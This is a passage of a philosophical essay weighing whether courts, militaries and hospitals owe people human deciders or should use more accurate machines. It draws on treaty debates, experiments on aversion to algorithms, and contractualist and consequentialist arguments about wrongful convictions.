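Sparing someone from doing wrong is a real benefit, but it goes to that person, while the victim's family suffers from having nobody to hold responsible. If the killing happens either way, it would be odd to tell the family that at least nobody is guilty of it. The benefit is more persuasive when the weapon also produces better results, because fewer crimes would spare both the victims and the soldiers who would have committed them.

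The argument also depends on a responsibility gap. If the commander is fully responsible for what the machine does, the army has only moved the guilt from the soldier to her. Defenders of autonomous weapons therefore can't claim both that someone will always be responsible for the weapons' mistakes and that no one is guilty of them.

### The debate over a treaty in 2025 and 2026

Governments discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons in Geneva on 16–20 November 2026, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reports that 98 countries supported binding rules by midweek. Decisions under the convention require consensus, and Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States and Russia prevented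 a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026) reports that experts will continue drafting rules until 2028 and recommend whether these should be binding.

Some arguments in this debate are about results. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned before the conference that failing to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". At the same talks in 2018, the United States argued that autonomous functions could reduce civilian casualties. The two sides disagree about what the weapons would do, so evidence about the weapons' reliability could in principle settle that part of the dispute.

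AI companies have also argued mainly from results. Google withdrew its pledge not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025, saying that democracies should lead AI development and that companies should help governments protect people. A year later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to let the US military use the company's models in fully autonomous weapons. He said current models were not reliable enough, but accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. OpenAI's Sam Altman included human responsibility for the use of force among his company's principles, which could be either a principled demand for an answerable person or a precaution against mistakes.

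Other people object on principle. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called autonomous weapons "morally repugnant" in May 2025. The campaign Stop Killer Robots has long said that letting machines make life-or-death decisions "crosses a fundamental moral line". But its stated reason was that robots would lack the judgment to tell soldiers from civilians, which is an objection about reliability. Someone who objects on principle needs a reason that would still apply to a robot with excellent judgment.

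The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) combines both kinds of reason. Since 2021 it has recommended banning weapons whose effects users can't predict and, partly on ethical grounds, autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged governments to preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. People can support this demand because they expect human control to prevent mistakes, or because they think only a human may decide to kill.

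The reason for banning autonomous weapons would affect how long a treaty should last. If the reason is that the weapons make too many mistakes, governments should review the ban as the weapons improve. Amodei's position is compatible with such a review. If the reason is that a machine may not decide to kill, better sensors alone are no reason to lift the ban, though saving enough civilian lives might still outweigh the objection.

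## What experiments show about why people prefer human deciders

A poll that asks only whether people want a human decider can't show whether they object to machines on principle or expect better results from a human, and many respondents may never have considered which is their reason.

Experimenters can try to separate the two kinds of reason by telling participants how well the machine performs. If people accept a machine that does as well as a human, their objection was about results. If they still object, they may have a duty-based reason, or they may disbelieve the experimenter or worry about results that the figures don't cover, such as doctors losing their skills. When both perform equally well, people can choose the human without accepting worse performance, so even a slight preference can determine their answer. A stricter test is to have the machine outperform the human and count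 how many people still refuse it.

### Decisions with known results

In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, the psychologists Bigman and Gray (2018) asked Americans and Canadians to rate, from 1 to 5, how suitable a human or a machine was to make various life-changing decisions. Each participant rated only one decider, and about 240 people took part in each of the experiments below. The effect size is the difference between the human's and the machine's average ratings divided by the typical spread of individual answers. Psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

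| Decision | Human | Machine | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.60 |
| Whether to grant parole | 3.42 | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| Whether to operate on an injured child, who then dies | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| Whether to operate on an injured child, who then recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 | 0.62 |

People preferred the doctor even when the machine's decision led to the child's recovery. The gap was smaller than when the child died, but the recovery may not explain the difference, because only the version in which the child died described the machine as lacking compassion. A drone-strike experiment offers a better comparison. In it, 485 people read about a strike ordered by either a colonel or a computer. The strike either killed a terrorist and slightly injured some bystanders, or missed him and killed four children. The colonel scored 1.63 points higher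 on average, and the gap did not differ significantly between the successful and failed strikes.

This is still quite different from the equal-output case, because one good result doesn't show that the decider is reliable. The operation had only a 5 per cent chance of killing the child, so even a careless decider would probably have avoided a death. In their last experiment, Bigman and Gray gave participants success rates instead. When the doctor and the machine both had a 75 per cent success rate, only 7 per cent of participants chose the machine. A second group was given rates of 95 per cent for the machine and 75 per cent for the doctor, and 72 per cent of that group chose the machine.

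This suggests that about two-thirds of people would give up their preference for the doctor if the machine succeeded in 20 more of every 100 decisions. If they had a duty-based reason for that preference, a gain of this size was enough to outweigh it. The 28 per cent who stayed with the doctor either had a stronger objection or doubted the figures.

However, the machine's success rate had no significant effect when participants rated either a machine or a doctor instead of choosing between them. A machine that succeeded 95 per cent of the time scored 2.63, while a doctor who succeeded 75 per cent of the time scored 2.94, a difference that could be due to chance. Everyone in this experiment had read that doctors succeed 75 per cent of the time, but nobody had to give up the better machine to get the doctor. Surveys about AI doctors that don't mention the alternative may therefore make opposition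 look firmer than it is.

### What people think machines lack

Bigman and Gray think people object to machine deciders partly because they believe machines can't fully think or feel. Participants rated the machines well below humans on the ability to think and close to the bottom of the scale on the ability to feel. In most of the experiments, both beliefs helped account statistically for the gap in acceptability between human and machine deciders. This is weak evidence that the beliefs cause the objection, because people who already dislike a machine may also rate its mind poorly.

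Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which the decider was always human. Participants gave a colonel 3.24 when he was described as having a strong capacity for emotion, and 2.76 when he was described as having little. His ability to think made a similar difference. People therefore seem to dislike an unfeeling decider even when he is human, which fits the reluctance to send a soldier who feels nothing about killing. But when Bigman and Gray gave a medical machine an expressive voice and had it claim to have emotions, its acceptability did not rise significantly. Participants still rated its ability to feel below 2 out of 5, so most of them probably didn't believe the claim.

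The belief that machines can't feel could support either a duty-based or an outcome-based reason for preferring human deciders. Someone might think, like Susienka, that only a being with feelings can bear the moral weight of a decision. Someone else might expect an unfeeling machine to overlook suffering and so choose badly.

Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) propose another explanation in *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*, that people expect algorithms to be consequentialists. To *maximise* is to pick whichever option scores best on a chosen measure and ignore everything else, including how that result is achieved. In their first experiment, 707 people considered decisions by a health insurer, such as which medicines to cover. Participants rated an algorithm as more likely than an employee to maximise, by 0.83 points on a five-point scale.

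In two further experiments, Dietvorst and Bartels told 606 people that a human and an algorithm performed equally well. The decisions ranged from who should receive shop coupons to whom a helicopter should rescue first from a flood. On a scale from 1 (only the human) to 7 (only the algorithm), the average rating was about 4.4 for the decisions with the least moral content and about 3.1 for the one with the most. People slightly favoured the algorithm for trivial decisions and favoured the human when they thought morality was at stake, so they don't simply dislike algorithms.

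If people object to maximising, they should also object to a human who maximises. To test this, Dietvorst and Bartels asked 1,605 people how likely they would be to leave a health insurer that was changing how it decided which prescriptions to cover. Some participants read that the new decider would learn to maximise measurable outcomes. The table gives the average answers, from 1 (would not leave) to 5 (would leave), for participants who passed a comprehension check.

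| New decider | No mention of maximising | Trained to maximise |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | 2.10 | 2.66 |
| Algorithm | 2.91 | 3.08 |

The training made the employee much less popular but had less effect on the algorithm's popularity, presumably because people already assumed that the algorithm would maximise. The gap between the two fell from 0.81 to 0.42. About half of the objection to the algorithm therefore seems to be to how it decides, and a human can decide the same way. An algorithm that respected moral limits might avoid that part of the objection. The rest may be an objection to machines as such, but Dietvorst and Bartels suggest that people may expect even a trained employee to keep considering moral rules.

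But people can also object to maximisation because of the outcomes they expect. The description didn't specify whose outcomes the insurer would maximise, so a customer could reasonably suspect that it meant profits. She might then leave because she expected the insurer to refuse her medicine.

### The perceived fairness of AI judges

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) asked Americans to assess legal cases involving a fictional man, John Smith. Smith sought a refund for a camera, bail on a drugs charge or a light sentence for manslaughter, and lost in every case. The decider was either a human or an algorithm, both described as highly competent. The researchers also varied whether Smith had a hearing and whether anyone could understand the decider's reasoning.

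Participants thought the human proceedings were fairer. But a hearing made the algorithm's proceedings seem fairer too, even though Smith only spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. An algorithm that offered a hearing or understandable reasoning could seem as fair as a human who offered neither, so participants seem to have been willing to give up a human judge for a better procedure. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would say that such an algorithm still lacks what matters most, because nobody could put it on trial.

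The participants' other answers suggest that many of them were thinking about results. The belief that a human judge would be more accurate and thorough explained more of the fairness gap than the belief that a human would understand Smith or give him a voice. Participants held this belief even though they had read that the algorithm was very accurate, which shows how hard it is to control expectations about performance in an experiment. The analysis was exploratory, and "thorough" is ambiguous because a thorough judge both makes fewer mistakes and gives the defendant the consideration that Behrends and colleagues think deciders owe.

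In a larger project, *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, some of the same researchers (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) asked 7,651 people about decisions by a human, by an algorithm, and by a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation but had the final say. Participants judged the third arrangement as fair as a purely human decision, even when the human hardly scrutinised the recommendation. The fairness gap closed completely among white and conservative participants, but not in every group. Similarly, in Bigman and Gray's surgery example, 64 of 100 people wanted a doctor with a machine's advice, 32 wanted the doctor alone and four wanted the machine alone.

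It is hard to find a good reason to be satisfied with a judge who barely looks at the case. She will catch few mistakes, and she doesn't properly consider the defendant's arguments or bear the moral weight of the sentence. Participants may have imagined her doing more than the description said. They may also have wanted someone who could answer for the decision, the one duty-based demand that a judge with final authority might meet without much thought. But it is doubtful that she could meet even this demand, since she could say little to defend a decision she had hardly examined.

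### Occupations that people want to keep human

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School surveyed 2,357 American adults for their working paper *Performance or Principle* (2025). According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, respondents rated samples from a list of 940 occupations. They first considered AI as it was, then imagined AI that did the job better than people and at lower cost. The share of occupations in which the public supported automation rose from 30 to 58 per cent.

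Support didn't rise for a small group of occupations that includes clergy, childcare workers and therapists. These occupations scored high on a scale of moral repugnance that Friis and Riley developed to measure the belief that using AI for something is wrong whatever the benefits. People reject AI on moral grounds for some other occupations even though it can already do the work, such as school psychologists and fraud examiners. They would accept AI in others, such as cashiers and conveyor operators, before it is able to do the job.

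The survey is good evidence that most resistance to automation depends on performance, though asking people to rate the same job twice may have encouraged them to change their answers. It is weaker evidence about high-stakes decisions. A priest or a childminder mainly offers care or companionship, and someone can believe that a machine can't provide these without believing that it would be wrong for one to decide a bail case. In some of the remaining 42 per cent of occupations, people may also have objected to AI for reasons other than principle, such as worry about unemployment.

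### Cases where people prefer the machine

In most of these experiments, people judged decisions about strangers. *Ruled by robots* (2024) instead studied people affected by the decisions. In its online experiment on redistributing money, over 60 per cent of participants preferred an algorithm to a human decider. Concern about bias did not explain this preference, although the researchers had expected that people might choose the algorithm for its impartiality.

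The same participants nevertheless had a higher opinion of the decisions that humans made. Their opinions depended mainly on what they stood to gain and on their ideas of a fair distribution. People's choice of decider can therefore differ from their satisfaction with its decisions, and a court could go wrong by using a poll about one to infer the other. Losing money in an experiment is also much less serious than losing one's liberty.

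People can also prefer a machine to enforce ethical rules if they distrust the human who would otherwise do it. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) described companies that wanted to follow ethical rules but could make more money by breaking them. Either an AI system or a human executive checked compliance. Among 259 people who read about an athletic shoe maker, those who read about the AI were slightly more willing to buy the shoes (4.88 against 4.53 out of 7, an effect size of 0.26). The effect was larger (0.73) in an experiment with 299 people about a bank, and participants suspected the AI of fewer hidden motives than the executive.

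Participants in the bank experiment had a particular reason to distrust the executive, whose company paid its executives according to profits. In a final experiment without the executive, 302 people rated whether an AI called Evalu8 or a person called Everett would act more ethically, on a scale from 0 (favouring Everett) to 100 (favouring Evalu8). The average was 47 when the job was to enforce existing rules and 34 when it was to decide what the rules should be, so people were roughly evenly divided about enforcement but preferred the human for making moral decisions. Sentencing involves both, because a judge must apply the law but often has to decide how much each fact about the defendant should count.

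People see a drawback to rigid enforcement when they imagine being subject to it. Woodruff, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *A cold, technical decision-maker*, held workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States, using examples such as job applications and stroke diagnosis. Participants thought AI was good at mechanical tasks but largely incapable of morally complex judgment. They also valued what the researchers call *negotiability*, the chance to go beyond the formal criteria and work around the system. An applicant may want this because she expects a human to treat her as an individual, or simply because she hopes to persuade the human, a motive that concerns only the outcome for herself.

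### Whether these intuitions are evidence of a duty

Moral philosophers often test theories against what people think about particular cases, and a defender of human judges can do the same. People object to machine deciders in courts, hospitals and war, some of them even when the machine performs better. They also say that machines can't think or feel, which is close to what Susienka and Sparrow concluded on other grounds. People who object on principle could be wrong, but the simplest explanation for their objections may be that they have noticed a real duty.

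Huq's suggestion that the feeling of insult may fade supports a rival explanation, that people object to AI judges because such judges are new. People are often uneasy about new things, so they would probably object at first even if no one had a duty to provide human judges. If so, their unease is not evidence of a duty. People accept computers as moral deciders more readily when they already know of computers doing such work, which gives this explanation some support. Bigman and Gray suggest that people in Japan, who may be more used to robots, might object less than North Americans, but they did not test this.

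Neither argument is decisive as it stands. People can get used to injustice, so a duty might remain after everyone had stopped noticing it. A society that had always jailed people for debt might see nothing wrong with the practice. Many prejudices also last for centuries, so an objection could persist despite long familiarity without being correct.

Learning why the objection fades, if it does, would be more informative. Suppose a government introduces AI judges for small claims in randomly chosen districts, and researchers survey the residents for ten years. If residents come to accept the machine without learning anything about its verdicts, their original objection probably came from habit. If only those who learn of its good record accept it, they were worried about results. If people who know the record and have used both kinds of court still object, that would be better evidence of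 a duty, especially if they can defend their objection after hearing the arguments against it.

A quicker test would check whether people object most to decisions that would breach the supposed duty. If they object because defendants are owed recognition, a judge who signs a machine's sentence unread should seem nearly as bad to them as the machine. The finding that minimal human scrutiny closes the fairness gap counts against this prediction, and suggests that some people care more about having a human in the courtroom than about what a human judge is supposed to provide. If they object because blame requires a human decision, they should mind a machine that sentences a burglar more than one that confines a patient with tuberculosis. Nobody seems to have tested this.

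Such tests also have to account for how easily moral opinions change. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, gave 165 people in Russia moral dilemmas, mostly about whether to sacrifice one life to save several. Some participants first heard unpopular answers from a supposed AI system, and others heard them from actors posing as fellow participants. The supposed AI influenced people about as much as the actors did when it added a sentence or two of justification, but less when it gave only answers. People who went along with the actors often wrote down a different answer in private, whereas those who heard the AI's justifications almost never did.

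The researchers think this challenges the assumption that people accept only human moral decisions. The challenge is indirect, because the participants still made the choice themselves, and a person can take a machine's advice but refuse to let it decide. The result matters more for the ten-year study. If residents discuss the new courts with AI systems, some may come to accept AI judges because a chatbot gave them a plausible argument, and researchers could mistake this for the effect of familiarity.

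## Weighing duties against errors

Suppose a court owes defendants a human judge. It also has a duty not to imprison innocent people, and these duties can conflict if a machine is more accurate than human judges. In an imaginary court that tries 10,000 people a year, human judges wrongly convict 300 of them and a machine would wrongly convict 200. Both acquit the same number of guilty people, and a wrongly convicted person spends an average of three years in prison. If the court keeps its judges, it convicts 100 more innocent people each year, who serve a total of 300 years. The court would have to weigh this harm against its duty to give all 10,000 defendants a human judge.

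### Four possible answers

Someone who believes in an *absolute right* to a human judge would keep human judges even if the machine never convicted an innocent person. Most absolute prohibitions concern acts, such as intentionally killing the innocent, and a person can obey all of them by doing nothing. A right to a human judge is harder to treat as absolute because the court has to provide the judge, and if the machine is more accurate, doing so means imprisoning more innocent people. An absolutist might reply that the court doesn't intend these mistakes, but a court that adopts a machine to prevent mistakes doesn't intend to insult defendants either.

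On a *threshold* view, the right to a human judge gives way only when honouring it would do too much harm. If the threshold is 500 extra wrongful convictions a year, the court keeps its judges, because they wrongly convict only 100 more people than the machine would. But a country with 50 such courts would convict 5,000 more innocent people by keeping its judges, so it could replace them all, even though each defendant's chances are the same as before. It seems odd for people to lose the right because they live in a large country. A threshold set as a rate avoids this problem but still creates a sharp cutoff. If the right gives way at one extra wrongful conviction per 100 defendants, this court may use the machine, but an otherwise identical court where the machine would prevent 99 wrongful convictions instead of 100 would have to keep every judge.

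Anyone who thinks that a defendant's claim to a human judge can be outweighed has to say how much it weighs. The 300 years of undeserved prison that the machine would prevent come to about 11 days for each of the 10,000 defendants. The court should therefore keep its judges only if the reason to give one defendant a human judge outweighs the reason to spare someone 11 days of undeserved prison. Any court that chooses between the judges and the machine in effect decides whether respect for a defendant outweighs those 11 days, crude as that comparison may seem. Even a perfect machine would save only 33 days per defendant, so anyone who thinks that a human judge matters more than sparing someone 33 days would keep the judges in this court however good the machine became.

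The remaining answer is that the court has no duty-based reason to provide a human judge. The court should then use the machine even if it wrongly convicted 299 people where judges would have wrongly convicted 300, unless the change had bad effects elsewhere. Anyone who gives this answer must accept that when a machine gives a burglar the same sentence a careful judge would have chosen, she loses nothing the court owed her.

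Few defenders of human judges are absolutists. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson claim only that some judgments must stay human, so accuracy can decide the rest. Susienka accepts that using AI may sometimes be the best option all things considered, but wants people to be clear about what they are giving up and to limit the damage. These positions fit the pro tanto view best, although none of these writers says how much more accurate a machine would have to be to outweigh the reasons for keeping a human judge.

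### The duty not to punish the innocent

The court wrongs each innocent person it sends to prison, so it also has a duty-based reason to use the more accurate decider. Keeping the judges therefore does not simply put duty before results.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin explains this wrong in *A Matter of Principle* (1985) by distinguishing two kinds of harm. *Bare harm* is the suffering and loss of freedom that a punishment causes, whether or not the person deserves it. *Moral harm* is the further injury of being punished unjustly, which occurs even if nobody discovers the mistake. If a community wrongly executes a sick old man for treason, the bare harm may be small because he had little time left, but the moral harm may be very great.

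Dworkin asks whether the right of innocent people not to go to prison includes a right to the most accurate trial possible. Juries of 25 might make slightly fewer mistakes than juries of 12, but trials would take longer and cost more. If defendants had such a right, the state could never spend money on improving roads if spending it on trials would prevent even one more mistake. Dworkin thinks most people would find that too severe. People accept some risk of injustice for modest benefits in their own lives, for example when they sign contracts or trust friends.

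Dworkin also rejects the opposite extreme, an imagined "cost-efficient society" that never knowingly convicts an innocent person but designs its trials by comparing the suffering of people convicted by mistake with the savings to everyone else. Such a society would have to believe that framing someone does great moral harm but convicting someone by mistake does none, and he finds that belief very implausible.

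If Dworkin is right, a court can keep its judges without automatically violating the rights of the extra 100 people it convicts, but it must count the moral harm to them. The court has a better excuse in one way than a state that saves money on juries, because having a human judge benefits defendants themselves.

Deontologists often resist arithmetic of this kind. In the case that Rawling describes, many of them refuse to kill one innocent person to stop other people from killing several, partly because someone else would commit those killings. That reason does not apply here, because the court itself convicts people whether it uses a human or a machine. In choosing between them, it chooses how many innocent people it will imprison.

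Citizens may also have a more general claim to competent officials. Zsolt Kapelner's *Why not Rule by Algorithms?* (in the journal issue *Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Balogh, Szalai and Zvolenszky, 2019) discusses Jason Brennan's view that people have a right to competent government. If they do, governments have a pro tanto obligation to replace less competent rulers with more competent ones, and Kapelner asks whether these could be algorithms. He adds that a person who can coerce another is at high risk of treating them as an inferior. A set of algorithms with no will of its own doesn't create that risk in the same way.

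Kapelner still rejects rule by algorithms because he thinks it would impermissibly restrict people's freedom. But his example is an entire government that runs without human supervision. The objection is weaker against using a machine in a single court if elected legislators can remove the machine.

### Each person's prospects

The court could also ask what each person would have reason to choose before knowing how her trial will end. This gives an argument for the machine that appeals to respect for individuals:

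1. Each defendant has a 3 per cent chance of a wrongful conviction if a judge tries her and a 2 per cent chance if the machine does.
2. For each defendant, having a human judge is not worth an extra 1 per cent chance of a wrongful conviction.
3. Therefore, each defendant has more reason to choose the machine.
4. A court respects people by choosing what each of them has most reason to choose.
5. Therefore, respect for each defendant favours the machine.

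A deontologist can accept the argument because it doesn't add one person's losses to another's. But its second premise repeats the earlier 11-day trade-off, since 1 per cent of three years is about 11 days. A defendant who cares a great deal about facing a human could reject that premise.

The first premise is true only for people who don't know whether they are guilty, and real defendants usually know. Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 are innocent. An innocent defendant's risk of wrongful conviction then falls from 15 to 10 per cent, which saves her 55 days in prison on average. A guilty defendant can't be wrongfully convicted, so she gains nothing from the machine and loses her human judge.

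The argument works better if the people choosing are citizens who don't know whether anyone will ever accuse them. Dworkin takes this standpoint when he discusses rules of evidence. A less accurate rule can treat citizens as equals if each is equally likely to stand trial while innocent and to share in the savings. Applying the rule later to a particular defendant is then fair, just as it is fair to hold people to a coin toss they agreed to. The court could similarly tell the guilty defendant that the machine was a good choice for her when she could still have ended up on trial while innocent. This answer is reasonable, but only if she had the same prospects as everyone else.

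Philosophers have examined this kind of reasoning in a debate about *contractualism*, T. M. Scanlon's moral theory. It holds that an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Contractualists compare people's complaints one at a time without adding them up, so they would save one person from a fatal illness rather than spare any number of others a headache.

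Contractualists disagree about what to do when nobody knows who will suffer. *Ex ante* contractualists consider each person's complaint before the outcome is known, and give it less weight the less likely the harm is. *Ex post* contractualists give full weight to the complaint of whoever will end up harmed, even if nobody can yet identify that person.

In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger (2018) discusses an example by the philosopher Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each child with one paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of full recovery and a 0.1 per cent chance of death. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the riskier vaccine has an expected value of 9.99 for every child.

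Frick would use the riskier vaccine, because the doctors could tell each family that they had done what was best for that family's child. An ex post contractualist would leave a million children with a paralysed leg each, because the riskier vaccine will almost certainly kill at least one child, and a child who dies has a stronger complaint than one with a paralysed leg. Frick's answer seems better, and it supports using the machine in the court example, provided that having a human judge is worth less to each person than the difference in risk.

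### When the machine raises some people's risk

Now suppose that 1,000 of the defendants need an interpreter, and that the machine often misunderstands translated testimony.

| Defendants | Wrongful convictions by judges | Wrongful convictions by the machine | Risk with judges | Risk with the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 who need an interpreter | 30 | 80 | 3% | 8% |
| 9,000 others | 270 | 120 | 3% | 1.3% |
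| All 10,000 | 300 | 200 | 3% | 2% |

The machine still convicts 100 fewer innocent people, but it now raises the risk of wrongful conviction by five percentage points for each defendant who needs an interpreter and lowers it by 1.7 points for everyone else. Since an ex ante contractualist gives priority to the strongest individual complaint, she would keep the judges. She would do the same if only ten defendants needed an interpreter, because she does not add together the complaints of the other 9,990. It is hard to believe that ten people's extra risk should always outweigh the imprisonment of 100 innocent people.

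Dworkin's principle of equality also counts against the machine. He holds that no political decision may deliberately impose a much greater risk of moral harm on one citizen than on another. With the machine, defendants who need an interpreter face six times the risk other defendants face.

This court can avoid the problem by using both judges and the machine. If judges try the people who need an interpreter and the machine tries everyone else, the court convicts 150 innocent people, fewer than with only judges or only the machine. Nobody's risk of wrongful conviction is higher than it was with the judges. This would be much less attractive if the risk depended on race, because the court would have to send defendants to different courtrooms by race.

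Sometimes a court knows that a machine is worse for some people but can't tell who they are. Rüger argues that ex ante contractualism goes wrong in such cases. He imagines a villain who has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, 25 of which are made of extra-heavy glass. You must choose whether the villain shoots at the ordinary box and kills the person inside, or shoots at the other 25, whose occupants will survive with disfigurements that reduce their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you refuse, everyone dies.

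If you can see that the hostage Zeta is in the ordinary box, both ex ante and ex post contractualists will tell you to save her. If the boxes are opaque, an ex ante contractualist must let someone die, because each hostage's expected well-being is 9.6 if the villain kills one person and 9.5 if he injures 25. Rüger sees no reason why being able to look into the boxes should matter.

A court could exploit the same feature of the theory by never checking which defendants the machine treats badly. Those defendants would have a strong complaint if officials knew who they were. Otherwise, as far as anyone knows, each defendant's risk is only 2 per cent, and the machine seems justifiable to all. Frick thinks a risky policy can still be justifiable to everyone when finding out who will suffer would be very expensive. That is sensible, but it doesn't excuse a court that could compare error rates cheaply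 and chooses not to.

*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes giving a complaint less weight when the objective risk is lower, regardless of what people know, so a court could not improve its position by staying ignorant. But a program that always gives the same answer to the same file will either convict an innocent defendant or acquit her, so her objective risk of conviction may already be 100 per cent or zero. If judges are less predictable, the theory could favour them because their mistakes are more random, which is not a good reason to prefer them.

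### Complaints from the people convicted

An innocent person in prison may not care that the machine was likely to reach the right verdict in her case. She may think that complaints belong to people who actually suffer harm, and that hers should count in full. But innocent people convicted by human judges can complain just as strongly, so her complaint doesn't seem to favor human judges over machines.

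Suppose 150 innocent people would be convicted whether the court used judges or the machine. Replacing the judges would then spare 150 other innocent people but convict 50 whom a judge would have acquitted. Each of those 50 could complain that a judge would have acquitted them, and if the court keeps its judges, each of the 150 whom the machine would have spared has the same complaint in reverse. An ex post contractualist who compares only the strongest complaint on each side will find the two equally strong. She could reasonably break the tie by counting the people on each side, which favors the machine by 150 to 50.

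*Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* argues that contractualists should give priority to "definite" standpoints, which they know belong to actual people, over standpoints that may belong to nobody. The distinction could matter if a machine had a tiny chance of making one terrible mistake. It makes little difference in this court, because some innocent people will almost certainly go to prison under either arrangement.

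The people convicted do have a better argument about what should happen afterwards. In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Endörfer (2025) discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who gets no benefit from air travel but loses an arm when debris falls from a passing aircraft. Jeb's lifetime risk of such an injury was one in a million. Endörfer argues that ex ante contractualists can justify compensating him only for that risk, not for his arm, and calls this result callous.

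Defendants who need an interpreter would be in a similar position if the court used the machine for everyone, because the machine only worsens their prospects. Suppose fair compensation for three undeserved years in prison is $300,000. Compensating each of these defendants for five extra percentage points of risk would then cost $15,000. Most would be paid for a harm they never suffered, while those wrongly imprisoned would receive a twentieth of fair compensation. The court should pay the full amount to each person it wrongly convicts, whether a human or the machine made the mistake.

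Contractualists can also recognise a complaint about the machine that is unrelated to risk. Endörfer reports Rahul Kumar's distinction between *instrumental* reasons to reject a principle, which concern how it benefits or burdens someone, and *intrinsic* reasons, which concern what it means to permit that kind of conduct. A defendant who thinks a machine can't give her recognition respect has an intrinsic reason. Contractualists would have to weigh this reason against the complaint of an innocent person in prison. It doesn't get stronger when more defendants share it, even if all 10,000 do.

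### Counting human judgment as a good result

Consequentialists can count a person's being judged by another person as good in itself and weigh that good against the harm of mistakes. This broader sense of "results" includes how a decision is made, which the equal-output case excludes. A consequentialist who uses it could prefer a human judge even if the human and the machine reached the same verdicts and caused all the same effects.

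Dworkin allows a similar translation of moral harm. He argues that people who deny that an innocent prisoner suffers additional harm because her punishment is unjust can still say the world has gone worse because of the injustice, and that his argument would work in much the same way. Such a translation lets a court compare things that otherwise seem impossible to compare. It also explains why denying two people something they are owed is worse than denying it to one.

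Outcome-based reasons favor producing as much of a good result as possible, whereas duties are owed to particular people. Suppose that sending Maria's case to a machine would provoke a public outcry that won human judges for ten other defendants. Someone who only wants as many people as possible to have human judges should send Maria's case to the machine. A deontologist can object that the court owes Maria a human judge and may not use her to get human judges for other people.

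A consequentialist can try to avoid this conclusion by arguing that following a rule that gives everyone a human judge has the best results in the long run. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such *indirect consequentialism* as an attempt to mimic the attractive parts of deontology. Dworkin distrusts this kind of defence because he thinks its supporters rarely have evidence about long-run results and instead assume that the results must support their moral conviction. His distrust seems fair here, because nobody has measured the long-run effects of guaranteeing human judges.

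Adding up small benefits can cause a different problem. Suppose having a human judge is as valuable as avoiding 12 days of undeserved prison. For 10,000 defendants, that adds up to 329 years, more than the 300 years the extra innocent prisoners serve. A consequentialist should then keep the judges. An innocent prisoner might object that nobody should spend three years in prison to give many other people a much smaller benefit each.

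*Partial aggregation* is a compromise on which, as Tomi Francis explains it, many somewhat less serious harms can outweigh a serious harm, but no number of trivial ones can. On this view, the answer depends on whether going without a human judge is trivial compared with three years of wrongful imprisonment. Susienka would deny that it is. But if it is only as bad as 12 days in prison, it looks much closer to a trivial harm than to three years of wrongful imprisonment.

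A defender of human judges can reply that, before their trials, the defendants may all prefer to accept a 1 per cent risk of three years in prison in return for a human judge. If they do, the court is giving each of them a gamble she wanted, rather than sacrificing 100 people for the sake of the others, and the prisoner's objection loses much of its force. This reply uses the earlier argument from each person's prospects, but in support of human judges.

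### How high stakes affect the balance

When a machine is more accurate than a human judge, someone could cite the high stakes as a reason not to trust the judge, just as people who want human judges often cite them as a reason not to trust a machine.

A machine that lowers the risk of a wrongful conviction by one percentage point saves the average defendant 11 days of wrongful imprisonment if the sentence is three years, and about 110 days if it is 30 years. Higher stakes therefore increase the harm of keeping the less accurate judge, but they also increase what the court owes the defendant. Susienka's demand that someone bear the moral weight of a decision applies to a life sentence and hardly at all to a parking fine. If a human judge is ten times as important to someone facing 30 years as to someone facing three, the balance between duty and accuracy is the same in both cases.

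As the stakes rise, the value of a judge's attention and the harm of an error may grow at different rates. A judge can listen more carefully when more is at stake, but only up to a point, while an undeserved sentence keeps getting worse as it gets longer. If the value of her attention levels off, the case for the machine would be strongest for the longest sentences. Someone might reply that recognition matters most in the most serious decisions, but they would then have to say how many more innocent people should serve those sentences to preserve it.

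The size of the accuracy gap is often more useful to know than the stakes. In Microsoft's October 2026 study, the AI system's success rate on emergency-department cases was 33 percentage points higher than the physicians', and a diagnosis doesn't condemn the patient. Both facts favour using the machine, even though lives depend on the answer. When a judge has to choose between two equally reasonable sentences, the stakes may also be very high, but accuracy gives the machine no advantage, so even a weak duty-based reason could justify a human decision.

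### Letting people choose the decider

A court could let each defendant choose between a human and a machine judge, since she can presumably waive a right that belongs to her. American defendants can already waive a jury and ask for a trial by judge alone, although in federal courts the prosecution and the judge must agree. Even if the right to a human judge were absolute, so that the court could never take it away to reduce mistakes, the defendant might still be able to waive it to reduce her own risk.

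It is harder to let a defendant choose a machine if human judgment counts as a good result whether or not she wants it. A court that holds this view has some reason to send her to a judge against her will.

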